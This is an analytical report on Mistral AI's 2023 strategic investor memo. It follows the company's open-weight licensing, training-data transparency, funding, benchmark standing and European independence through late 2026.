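# Mistral AI's 2023 Investor Memo on Open Weights, European Sovereignty and Safety

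## What is the memo, and what does it argue?

Mistral AI is a French company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In spring 2023, before the company had trained a model or had a product, its founders wrote a seven-page "strategic memo" for prospective investors. They argued that a few American companies were taking control of a technology that whole economies would come to depend on, that these companies' secrecy made their models poorly suited to many businesses, and that a European company could win customers by opening its models. Investors put in €105 million, which was then Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first institutional sale of shares).

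The memo is undated. It mentions Italy's ban on ChatGPT "as of April 2023", and Mistral AI's own company history also dates the firm's founding to April. The funding round became public on 13 June. On 21 June Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, published the whole memo in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, with a summary by Smith and Lewin (2023). Several copies of the text survive, and one of them, Mistral AI's *mistral.ai strategic memo*, keeps the original seven pages.

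Some of the others have captions that get the funding round wrong. Jarvis's *Mistral.ai Strategic Memo* names Bessemer Ventures as lead investor and dates the round to 2019, though further down the page it says Mistral started in 2023. Dominguez (2026), in *Mistral raised €105M at seed with 6 employees, 4 weeks in*, names Lightspeed and Bessemer as co-leads, and The PM Archive (2026) repeats the mistake. The lead investor was Lightspeed Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm, which announced the deal on 13 June in *Building With Mistral* (2023).

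The memo uses "we" throughout and lists a founding team of six. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, came from Google's DeepMind, where he had been a lead contributor to Chinchilla, a study of how to train the best model with a fixed amount of computing. Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist, and Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta, where they had led the work on its language model Llama. The three had met as students in Paris. Of the other three founders, Jean-Charles Samuelian (Samuelian-Werve in the press) and Charles Gorintin ran the French health insurer Alan, and Cédric O had been President Macron's digital minister.

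Mistral now lists only the three researchers as founders. Fortune (2025) describes the others as advisers and shareholders, though Samuelian-Werve seems to have done much more than advise. In the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT, he showed the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel a two-page plan for an AI non-profit with French state backing. The group dropped the non-profit after he joined the researchers, and he persuaded Lightspeed to lead the round. So the worry about Europe's dependence predated the company.

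### Open and closed models

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it without asking its developer. If the developer keeps the file and lets customers send text to its servers and get text back through an application programming interface (API), the model is API-only. OpenAI sold its GPT models this way in 2023. If the developer instead lets anyone download the file, the model is open-weight.

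Mistral's founders call models with unpublished weights a "black box" and models with published weights a "white box", or "open-source". "Open-weight" is the more precise term for the latter, because a company can publish its weights and still keep its training data secret.

### The chain of argument

The founders begin by arguing that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) will raise productivity in all sectors, and that its market will grow 35% a year, from 10 billion in 2022 to 110 billion in 2030. The Decoder, a news site on AI, gives the figures in dollars and traces them to the market-research firm Grand View Research. At that rate, $10 billion does grow to about $110 billion in eight years, but the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 25% a year the market would reach about $60 billion, and at 45% about $195 billion. The forecast also covers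 the whole market, so it doesn't show which companies will earn the revenue.

Dozens of start-ups a month were then building products on top of other companies' models, but the founders expected most of the value to lie in "the hard-to-make technology", meaning the models themselves. Models are hard to make because training takes thousands of powerful machines and trillions of words of good text, and because hardly anyone has experience of doing it. The founders call the researchers who have that experience "the limiting factor", and three of the founders were such researchers. Antoine Moyroud, a partner at Lightspeed, put the number of people with comparable experience at 80 to 100 worldwide, in a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times as *Four-week-old AI start-up raises record €105m in European push* (2023). One investor told Smith and Lewin that this scarcity was a key reason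 for backing the team.

Mistral's plan depends heavily on that know-how because the company had little money by the standards of the field. The founders put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at "a few hundred million dollars". They say their experience will make their training 10 to 100 times as efficient as public methods. They give no measurement to support this range, which is wide enough to make a large difference to the company. Mensch's work on Chinchilla makes some gain believable. But Mistral's staff could take the know-how elsewhere, as the three founders did when they left DeepMind and Meta.

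Others doubted that the value would stay in the models at all. On 4 May 2023, Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published a leaked document by a Google researcher who predicted that open-source AI would outcompete both Google and OpenAI, though they said they disagreed with it. If that researcher was right, good free models would lower the price of all models, and Mistral, by releasing its own, would help destroy the value it hoped to capture. The founders planned to give some models away and keep the strongest for "negotiated access", meaning individual contracts. This gives them a way to avoid the problem, though they don't present it as one.

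Next comes the competition. A very small number of companies train the leading models and rent them out, all the major ones are American, and the largest, OpenAI, "appears to have hegemonic intention over the market". An oligopoly is forming, in other words. The founders then argue that the oligopoly's product has faults which business customers will mind:

- A customer has to send confidential business data and its users' personal data to a system it cannot inspect, usually on somebody else's cloud. When personal data leaves the customer's own territory, foreign law may reach it.
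- A customer who gets only text back cannot easily join the model to other components, such as a database or a system that handles images. The founders' example is Flamingo, a DeepMind model that Mensch had worked on, which combines a vision model and a text model and needs access to the inside of both.
- The provider keeps its training data secret, so the customer cannot know what the model has absorbed and might repeat. The founders call filtering the output "a slim and breakable guarantee".

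A company that releases its weights avoids the first two problems, since customers can run the model on their own machines and connect it to whatever they like. The third problem remains because weights do not reveal what went into the training, so the founders make a separate promise about data sources.

### Technological counter-positioning

The founders call this plan "technological counter-positioning". A newcomer counter-positions by offering something that established firms could copy but probably won't, because copying it would damage their existing business. OpenAI charged for access to models that nobody else could run. If it had published the weights of its best model, customers could have run it themselves and other hosts could have undercut OpenAI's price. The founders call such gaps "dead angles in our competitor's strategy"; "dead angle" is a literal translation of *angle mort*,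 French for blind spot.

The memo calls openness "an ideological differentiator from OpenAI" and, in the same sentence, gives its practical uses. Openness helps with hiring, since the researchers Mistral wanted could already earn well at Google or Meta and needed another reason to move. The founders report that their first five recruits are "extremely motivated by the European and open-source angle". Openness also speeds up development, because outside programmers ("motivated hackers") build applications that Mistral does not have to pay for. And it brings in business, because a company that has tried the free model is more likely to buy the paid one. Lightspeed made a similar sales case in its announcement, arguing that a customer with an open model need not fear being locked in to one supplier.

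Mensch took a different tone in public. In the LinkedIn post announcing the round, quoted in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded* (Taylor, 2023), he spoke of "a socially responsible vision of technology" and of spreading it as widely as possible. The two views are compatible, but the reasons given to investors are mostly instrumental. If open weights stopped attracting researchers and clients, most of the memo's case for releasing them would no longer hold.

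Counter-positioning also works only against rivals who sell what the newcomer gives away. Meta made most of its money from advertising, so it had much less to lose by giving models away. The week Sifted published the memo, Mowshowitz (2023) passed on a report in *AI 17 The Litany* that Meta was finalising an open model for commercial use. In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use, and the programmer Simon Willison judged them "really good". According to Sacra's *OpenAI Open Weights Challenge Mistral*, openness was then no longer enough to set Mistral apart, and it had to compete on running costs, regional deployment and what it could package for large companies.

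That weakens the counter-position but does not eliminate it. OpenAI offered its strongest models only through its API, and Mistral's founders had always meant to hold back their strongest from free release. The remaining difference is that the founders promised the weights would "always be accessible to our customers", even for licensed models, which OpenAI would find much harder to match.

### The sovereignty argument

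In debates about AI, sovereignty means the ability of a state or company to use the technology without depending on foreign suppliers, infrastructure or law. The word never appears in the memo, but the idea recurs throughout. Europe "has yet to see the appearance of a serious contender", the founders write, and they call this "a major geopolitical issue given the strength (and dangers) of this new technology". Cédric O made the economic argument to the Financial Times: "We do not want all the value to be captured by foreign companies." His argument depends on the earlier claim about where the value lies, because if most of the profit went to firms that build applications, Europe could rent American models and still do well.

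The legal version is more concrete and probably easier to sell to a bank or a hospital. But it mainly supports open weights, and only loosely supports choosing a European supplier. A German hospital that runs an American open-weight model on its own servers sends no patient data abroad. A European company could also address the same concern by running an API-only service entirely under European law, without releasing its weights. Offering both openness and a European home, as the founders wanted to do, is a good pitch, but a customer might need only one of them.

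Three firms cast doubt on the claim that Europe had no serious contender. Aleph Alpha, a German company founded in 2019, was also courting European businesses and, as The Decoder pointed out, already had several language models on the market. Stability AI, the London company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, had raised $101 million the year before. Bloomberg's *France's Mistral AI Raises $113 Million in Big EU Startup Debut* mentions that sum alongside Mistral's. Lightspeed had invested in Stability as well. DeepMind, also in London, was one of the most accomplished AI laboratories in the world and Mensch's previous employer, but it belonged to Google and, as the AI Now Institute records, merged with Google Brain in 2023.

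The claim therefore holds only if it means that no independent European company was yet competing with OpenAI at the top end of language models. That reading excludes DeepMind because Google owned it, and Stability because it was best known for images. Aleph Alpha is harder to exclude, and the founders don't mention it. Mistral's own funding wasn't purely European either. SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania* lists many European investors, including JCDecaux Holding, Exor Ventures and Sofina, but the lead investor was American.

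### First reception

Most of the early criticism concerned the funding round, and much of it came before outsiders had read the memo. Smith and Lewin describe a split between people who saw top researchers coming home to build a rival to OpenAI and people who saw venture capitalists losing their judgement, as they had over rapid grocery delivery in 2021. The Register focused on the lack of a product, in a report relayed by Slashdot's *Recipient of Europe's Largest Ever Seed Round Doesn't Even Have a Product*. The Financial Times saw "an element of Fomo" (fear of missing out) in an article reproduced as Today in the Markets' *French AI fundraising sensation shows Europe's got talent*. It also noted how large a stake the founders had given up. At a valuation of €240 million including the new money, €105 million buys about 44% of the company, while seed investors typically take 10% to 20%.

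None of this affects the memo's argument, because the size of a funding round doesn't show whether the plan it funds is sound.

Comments on the text itself were milder and mostly summarized it. Smith and Lewin remarked that Mistral was "singing from the same hymn sheet" as most European generative AI companies, which is a fair criticism of a memo about how Mistral is different. The Decoder compared the open approach with Meta's Llama and with Android, the phone software that Google gives away to win market share. Every's *Mistral AI Memo Review* called the raise "observably, nuts", but argued that mocking it was easy and that the bet deserved serious study. Its line-by-line notes were for paying subscribers.

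There is little commentary from that June and July on the memo's safety passages. Writers on AI safety were arguing about open weights at the time, but in response to other companies and proposals. Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and worries about human extinction, accused Meta of following a "do the worst possible thing" plan by open-sourcing its models. On the other side, Howard (2023) warned on 10 July, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power and could be counterproductive. Both arguments apply to Mistral's proposal. Pointed criticism of Mistral on safety came in the autumn, from 404 Media among others, after the company had released a model that people could test.

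## Has Mistral kept its models and data as open as the memo promised?

In the memo, Mistral AI's founders promised to "release models with a permissive open-source-software licence" that would be "largely above the competition in that category". A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets anyone use, change, resell and host a model with almost no conditions. In the same paragraph, the founders said they would protect their economic interests by "keeping the strongest and most specialised models reserved for negotiated access". Mistral could therefore close many of its models without breaking its promise, and how far it has done so has varied from year to year.

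| Date | Model | Public weights? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| 11 December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | No | Commercial terms |
| 29 May 2024 | Codestral | Yes | Non-production licence |
| 24 July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Yes | Research licence |
| 7 May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | No | Commercial terms |
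| 2 December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Yes | Modified MIT |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Yes | Mistral's own licence, adapted from MIT |

The 2023 releases match the promise closely. Mistral AI told users in *Mistral 7B* (2023) that they could use the model "without restrictions". In *Mixtral of experts* (2023), it claimed that Mixtral was the strongest open-weight model with a permissive license and reported that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks. Mistral ran these measurements itself, but the results are what the founders had told investors to expect.

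### The dispute of February 2024

Mistral AI released Mistral Large without public weights on 26 February 2024, the same day it announced a partnership with Microsoft. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) presented it as the second-best model available to anyone through an API, after GPT-4. Mistral Small, a smaller new model, was also API-only. The newsletter report *Mistral AI Extends Its Portfolio* called both models closed, and critics accused Mistral of abandoning openness.

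But in a memo that Sifted had published eight months earlier, the founders had said they would hold back some models, before they had built any. Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), which came out alongside Mistral 7B, also said the company would offer "optimised proprietary models" to businesses. Willison (2023) noted in December that Mistral's API already included a closed model, Mistral-medium, which was better than the widely downloaded Mixtral model.

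The criticism fails as a charge that Mistral broke its plan, but it has more merit as a complaint about how the company had presented itself. In the September 2023 post, Mistral described its mission as "to spearhead the revolution of open models" and predicted that open models would quickly overtake proprietary ones for most uses. It also committed to "release the strongest open models", which means the best of the models that are open, though a hurried reader could take it to mean that Mistral would open its best models. Unlike readers of the memo, people who knew Mistral only from its free downloads and that post had some reason to feel misled.

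### Weights with conditions

Three months later, Mistral published the weights of Codestral, a model for writing code, under a new licence that allowed only research and other non-commercial use. In *The Mistral AI Non-Production License*, Mistral AI (2024) explained that other companies were building "high-margin products" on its models, which "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". Mistral promised to keep releasing other models under Apache 2.0.

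The founders had expected OpenAI to be stuck with this problem. By 2024 Mistral was also selling access to its models and faced the same problem, so it kept the commercial rights for itself.

Mistral Large 2 followed in July 2024, with 123 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* lists it as open-weight under the company's research licence. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, judged it less open than Meta's Llama 3.1, released the day before, because commercial users had to use Mistral's paid API. Still, Mistral had now published the weights of its flagship, which the memo had not obliged it to do.

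Mistral AI's *Model weights*, a later documentation page, lists ten models or model families under Apache 2.0 and four under the restricted licences, with commercial licences for sale on request. Three of the four fit the memo's exception because they are large or specialised. Ministral 8B fits it badly because it was a small general model, which a reader of the memo would have expected to get for free. Mistral allowed only research use of it, but released a new 8-billion-parameter Ministral under Apache 2.0 in December 2025.

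That December release was the high point of Mistral's openness. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced the whole new family under Apache 2.0, including Large 3, which it called "our most capable model to date". Seven months earlier, the company had kept Medium 3 closed. Releasing its strongest model under such a permissive license went further than the founders had promised.

Mistral's flagship model stayed under Apache 2.0 for less than a year. Mistral published the weights for Medium 3.5 under what it calls a modified MIT licence, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' legal terms and dates these ones to 28 April 2026. It offered Large 4, the current flagship, through an API early in October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, with a condition that Large 3, the previous flagship, didn't have. Two days later, Mistral deprecated Large 3 and told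 developers to use Large 4 for new projects, as Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) shows. Anyone who has the Large 3 weights can keep running them, because Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for people who follow its terms.

### What the Large 4 licence allows

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* promises users "the power to own, customize, and control their AI", and for most users that promise holds. The licence is a short adaptation of the MIT licence, and Cornelißen (2026) explains its terms in *Mistral Large 4*. It allows people to use, change, retrain and pass on the model, commercially or otherwise. The exception is for companies in the business of "Model as a Service", which give outsiders access to a model through an API or hosted endpoint, with substantial control over its inputs.

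An insurer, for example, could install Large 4 in its own data centre and have its staff search contracts with it without further permission from Mistral. It could also sell a claims-handling product built on Large 4, provided that customers use a fixed function and don't get unrestricted access to the underlying model.

A cloud company that downloads the same file and charges customers to send their own prompts to it needs a separate licence from Mistral, whatever its size. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, asks for a separate agreement on Kimi K3 only once a company's group revenue reaches $20 million, though it also requires companies with very large products to credit the model.

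The condition depends on a company's business as well as on how it uses Large 4. According to Cornelißen, a firm that sells model hosting, or has an affiliate that does, needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use. Read literally, that would cover a cloud company that wanted Large 4 only for its own customer-service software. It is also unclear how the condition applies to products that let customers write almost any prompt, because the test is whether customers have "meaningful control over the inputs" and the licence doesn't define that phrase. Cornelißen advises anyone building such a product to ask Mistral first.

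The licence is not permissive, because it withholds hosting and resale rights from the firms most likely to want them. It also falls short of the usual definition of open source, which rules out discrimination against particular kinds of business. "Open-weight" is accurate, and Mistral uses that term in its announcement.

The restriction matters more for Large 4 than it would have for Mistral 7B, which can run on a single ordinary graphics card. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters. Cornelißen reports that the standard version needs eight Nvidia B300 data-centre chips, and concludes that most teams will need a data centre or a hosting company to run it. A business that can't afford the hardware has to rent the model from Mistral or from a host that has Mistral's agreement. The restriction applies to European hosts as well as American ones, which fits poorly with Mistral's offer of independence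 from suppliers.

None of this breaks the memo's promise. Large 4 is Mistral's flagship, and the founders reserved the right to keep their strongest models for negotiated access. Mistral negotiates with hosting companies and gives everyone else free access, so most users get better terms than the memo led them to expect. Mistral has kept its promise of permissive models that lead their category less well, since in 2026 it put conditions on the models it most wanted people to adopt.

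### Could paying customers get the weights?

The founders promised that customers would always have access to a model's "internals (architecture and trained weights)", with no exception for strong models. That makes the promise a stricter test of Mistral's API-only models than the complaint that they were closed.

Mistral repeated the promise publicly in September 2023, when it said it would distribute its proprietary models as "white-box solutions" with weights and source code. When it later announced Mistral Large, it offered "self-deployment", in which customers run Mistral's models on their own systems "with access to our model weights". Interested companies had to contact the sales team. The offer refers to "our models" without naming or excluding Mistral Large, and Mistral mentioned existing customers who had deployed this way.

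Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, pointed out that Medium 3 was proprietary but "very much available for self-hosting", on four or more graphics processors. The Decoder's *EU's leading AI startup Mistral unveils Medium 3 and Le Chat Enterprise* adds that companies could train it further. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* directs anyone who wants to deploy and customise the model to Mistral. A company that runs a model on its own machines has the weights in some form, though a contract could forbid it to inspect or study them.

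Whether Mistral kept the promise therefore depends on who counts as a customer. The founders probably meant that a business could always buy access to the weights, since the memo plans to sell API access "with the same endpoints as our competitor" and lists "licensing full access to the models (including the trained weights)" as a separate product. Mistral did advertise this option for Mistral Large and Medium 3. If the founders meant everyone who pays, Mistral broke the promise in December 2023 with its first closed model. Developers who later paid by the word for Mistral Large through the API never received any weights either.

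Mistral did not publish the price of this access or the number of customers who had it, so it is unclear how many could afford it. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also found that the company had not disclosed Medium 3's size or architecture to the public. An outsider can confirm that Mistral offered access on request, but not on what terms or whether it turned anyone down.

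### The training data

The founders criticised their rivals for keeping training data secret. They said Mistral would negotiate licences for "high quality data content", which it would use for training "in addition to scraped content". They also said some early backers were European content providers who would "open all necessary doors" to good datasets.

Mistral's help pages now state, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The company keeps the datasets proprietary for both its open-source and commercial models. The founders had promised only to license some of their data, not to publish it, but they had criticized other companies' products for the same lack of disclosure.

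Each year, a group of academic researchers scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave Mistral 18 for its Medium 3 model, compared with an average of about 40. That put it in the bottom group with Midjourney and xAI. Stanford CRFM's report on Medium 3 shows a zero on all 20 indicators about training data, from the size of the dataset to the name of any web crawler that gathered it. Mistral also scored zero on the other 14 indicators about how it built the model, such as the computing power it used.

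A year earlier Mistral had scored 55. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports the fall but warns that the criteria changed between the two years. Caution is also warranted because companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. In 2024 companies submitted their own reports and could publish new information in them, but in 2025 Mistral submitted none, so the index team compiled one from public sources.

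These changes probably explain only part of the drop. Anthropic didn't submit a report in 2025 either, and it lost 5 points under the new criteria. Mistral lost 37 points, the most of the six companies whose declines Wan and colleagues list, followed by Meta with 29.

Mistral also scored lower because the index assessed Medium 3, which had no public weights and so received zero for openness of weights. Large 3, which Mistral released a week before the index came out, would have earned that point. It would have done little to raise the data score, since the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information on either the pretraining or the fine-tuning data.

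Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the same European index on the day of Large 3's release, accused Mistral of "open-washing", or calling a model open-source when only its weights are open. Liesenfeld found this jarring because Mistral had recently signed a letter in favour of open data, and argued that open-washing draws attention away from projects that do document their data, such as the Swiss model Apertus. Anyone with the weights can test a model on new questions that can't have been in its training data, so Liesenfeld goes too far in saying that "true performance evaluation" is impossible without the data. But they can't check whether a published benchmark score comes from a model that was trained on the answers, or find out whose work went into the training. The founders complained about the second of these problems in 2023.

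AI companies are usually secretive about their data, and Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects they disclose least about. But this secrecy is avoidable, since IBM scored 95 and gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its training data.

Mistral's secrecy about its training data makes the promise to license data nearly impossible to check. The company said in 2023 that it had trained Mixtral on "data extracted from the open Web", which matches the scraped part of the founders' plan. It may have licensed a great deal since then without naming the sellers. Its best-known deal, announced in January 2025, is with the news agency Agence France-Presse. The deal lets Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, draw on the agency's text stories when it answers questions. That is closer to another idea in the memo, a model with optional access to outside sources, than to licensed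 training data.

Mistral says more about how it uses its users' data. Its terms of service, which Stanford CRFM's report quotes, allow it to train on what people type into the free, Pro and Student versions of its products unless they opt out. The memo's roadmap already included free consumer products, partly to collect "first-party usage data".

### The 1% foundation

The last openness pledge is the only one with a number. The founders said they would "dedicate 1% of our funding to a non-profit foundation" responsible for developing the open-source community. They didn't say when, or whether "our funding" meant the seed round they were raising or everything the company would ever raise. One per cent of the €105 million seed round is about €1 million, while one per cent of the total from Mistral's five main rounds up to September 2026 is about €58 million.

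Mistral didn't mention a foundation in either of two posts where the subject would have fit naturally. In September 2023 the company set out how it would support open-source developers, and named a GitHub repository and a Discord channel. In May 2024 it defended its record on openness while introducing the non-production licence. These omissions are weak evidence, since a company can fund a non-profit without writing about it in a post on something else.

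Mistral has helped open-source developers in other ways. When it released Mixtral, for instance, it contributed code to vLLM, a free program for running language models, so that people could use the model without proprietary software. But this was work by Mistral's engineers on its own model, whereas the founders had promised to fund a separate organisation.

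## Has Mistral become the independent European leader the memo foresaw?

Mistral came close to most of the early targets in the memo's dated roadmap and raised money much faster than planned. It is very unlikely to reach the biggest target, "the best technology within 4 years", which is due in spring 2027.

### The first-year roadmap

Mistral AI's founders aimed to have text models by the end of 2023 that would beat ChatGPT 3.5 and the March 2023 version of Google's Bard "by a large margin". Mixtral was on time, but Mistral reported only that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. That was impressive for an eight-month-old company, but less than the founders had forecast.

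They also planned to have a model by mid-2024 that could run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory "while being a helpful AI assistant". Mistral arguably met this goal nine months early with Mistral 7B. Its roughly seven billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, or about 4 gigabytes when users compress them to half a byte each. Mistral also released a chat version, though its helpfulness is a matter of opinion.

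The memo's target for the end of June 2024 was the best open-source text model, "with text and visual output". Mistral's flagship, Large 4, still doesn't meet that target literally, because it reads images but produces only text, as Cornelißen notes. The founders may have meant visual input, which they mention elsewhere in the roadmap. If so, Mistral was still a few months late, since its first image-reading model, Pixtral, appeared in September 2024.

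Fundraising went far better than the founders had planned. They expected to need "200M", with no currency given, in a Series A round in the third quarter of 2024. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral, reports that the Series A raised €385 million in December 2023. Mistral raised another €600 million in June 2024, still before the date planned for the Series A.

### The best technology within four years

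Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, combines nine evaluations in its Intelligence Index. At the end of October 2026, Mistral's Large 4 scored 26. Cornelißen compares that with 32 each for two Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3), 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

The preview version had scored 38 three weeks earlier, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between, so the later, lower score doesn't mean the model got worse.

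Large 4's score of 26 may be slightly too low. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, breaks it down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The coding figure combines two tests, and Mistral's reported results for the released model on those tests would put it at about 28. The index may have used the preview or different settings. Using Mistral's results would add only about two points to the total, and Large 4 would still be behind the Chinese models. Raschka also notes that the index mostly uses English text. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, and the score reflects little of that training.

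Newer scores are worse for Mistral. On 4 November, six days after the Large 4 release, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scores about 46 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that, on a separate index built for comparisons over time, Kimi's score on release day matched one that a closed model had reached only 64 days before. So a company outside the United States can get close to the frontier with open weights, but Mistral has not done so.

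Computing power is probably part of the reason. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". The founders had expected more efficient training to make up for a smaller budget, but whatever advantage they had in 2023 hasn't closed the gap.

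Large 4 does much better at coding. Mistral AI reports 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3% and GLM-5.3 scored 17.8%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, three weeks of extra training raised Large 4's score from 28% to 41%, one point above GLM-5.3. Graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64% of blind comparisons, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78%.

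These leads among open-weight models were real but narrow, and the Terminal-Bench lead lasted less than a week. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about 66% on that test. Moonshot had already announced K3.1 Pro when Mistral released Large 4, but Mistral compared its model with the older Kimi K3, whose weights were public.

In cybersecurity, Large 4 scores 51% on an Artificial Analysis index of how well models find, reproduce and fix software flaws. Stock called it the best open-weight model in the field, but Mistral's own chart shows two Chinese open-weight models ahead, at 56% and 57%. Large 4 also scores 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that asks a model to reproduce a real vulnerability and then patch it. Mistral acknowledges that several leading closed models score near zero on this test because they refuse the task. Large 4's lead therefore partly reflects its willingness to do the task, which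 is useful to a security team but isn't evidence of greater skill.

To have "the best technology" by spring 2027, Mistral would need to overtake, in about five months, closed models that score more than twice as high. It seems closer to the founders' more modest aim of becoming "a European leader". Downing reports that Large 4 ranked in independent tests as the best model from outside the United States and China. Mistral's finance chief also said, in an interview for Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, that the company had more than 125 large customers and was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026.

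### Did the value stay in the models?

The founders told investors that "most of the value" in generative AI would lie in the models themselves. The valuations of the leading companies are the best evidence for this. In September 2026, Landauro and Howcroft put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, OpenAI's at $852 billion and Mistral's at $24 billion. Both American companies make most of their money from models whose weights they have not released.

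A company whose models are a step behind has much less pricing power. Competition from free models arrived almost at once. When Sifted published the memo, Meta was about to release Llama 2, which SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes as the first open model to approach the frontier. By 2026 the pressure on prices was severe. Mistral launched the Large 4 preview at $1.36 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $4.18 per million of output, and roughly halved both prices within the month. Even so, an average task from the Intelligence Index costs $2.06 with Large 4 and $0.60 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Cornelißen. DeepSeek's model also scores higher, and its weights are free too.

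Mistral increasingly earns its money from services built around models. It sells Forge, a service companies use to train models on their own knowledge, and it hosts models with guaranteed service levels. Since August 2026 it has also hosted other developers' open models, as it announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. The first was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

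In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent AI infrastructure from Mistral in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to New Vision's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026). The companies did not disclose the exact value, but this one contract is clearly large compared with the $1 billion a year that Mistral expected from recurring sales.

The founders planned from the start to sell customisation and integration, so some of this follows the memo, but renting out chips and hosting a Chinese rival's model do not. Mistral would have less reason to do either if it were convinced that its own models held most of the value. Its models still matter commercially because they bring in customers who then buy its other services, and because training them gives its engineers the skills they sell. But the founders' claim that models would hold most of the value has turned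 out to be true mainly of the very best ones, which Mistral doesn't have.

### How independent is Mistral?

The founders had worried about the reach of foreign law and about dependence on a few American companies. The second worry became concrete in June 2026, when Anthropic had to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks because of an American export-control order, Nolan reports. Stock said "business continuity" was now the top request from Mistral's customers in regulated industries.

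How well Mistral protects them depends on which part of its business one looks at, starting with who owns it.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) |
| Series A | December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) |
| Series B | June 2024 | €600 million | General Catalyst (US) |
| Series C | September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
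| Series D | September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung (South Korea) |

The change of lead investors doesn't make Mistral a European-owned company. According to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, all three American firms and the chipmaker Nvidia took part again in 2026, and funds managed by BlackRock joined. Luxembourg and an EU-backed fund also joined, as the founders had hoped "institutions and states" would, though two years later than planned.

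The announcement doesn't give anyone's stake. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) puts the Series C at €1.7 billion and the valuation at €11.7 billion. The investors in that round therefore bought about 15% of the company between them. The Series D investors bought about 14%. According to Reuters' *Samsung in talks to invest in Mistral at 20 billion euro valuation*, Samsung was considering investing about €1 billion. That would buy less than 5%.

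A foreign minority shareholder doesn't normally bring customers' data under its own country's law and can't switch off a model, but it can refuse to fund the next round or press for a sale. A sale to an American company would be far more serious, because the buyer would control both the data and the service.

Mistral's distribution exposes customers more directly. In February 2024, Microsoft began offering Mistral Large through its Azure cloud, supplied Mistral with computing power and made a small investment of €15 million. The deal drew a sharp reaction in Brussels. Mistral had just argued for lighter rules in the AI Act, the European Union's AI law, partly on the grounds that Europe needed its own champions, and some members of the European Parliament felt misled. The European Commission said it would examine the agreement.

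The July 2026 deal partly reverses that relationship, since Microsoft now rents capacity from Mistral. Microsoft took no new shares, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, wrote that the deal revived the old questions about sovereignty. Mistral said the deal would help it finance and build its data centres faster. That means its expansion now relies heavily on one American customer, so Stanciuc's point seems fair.

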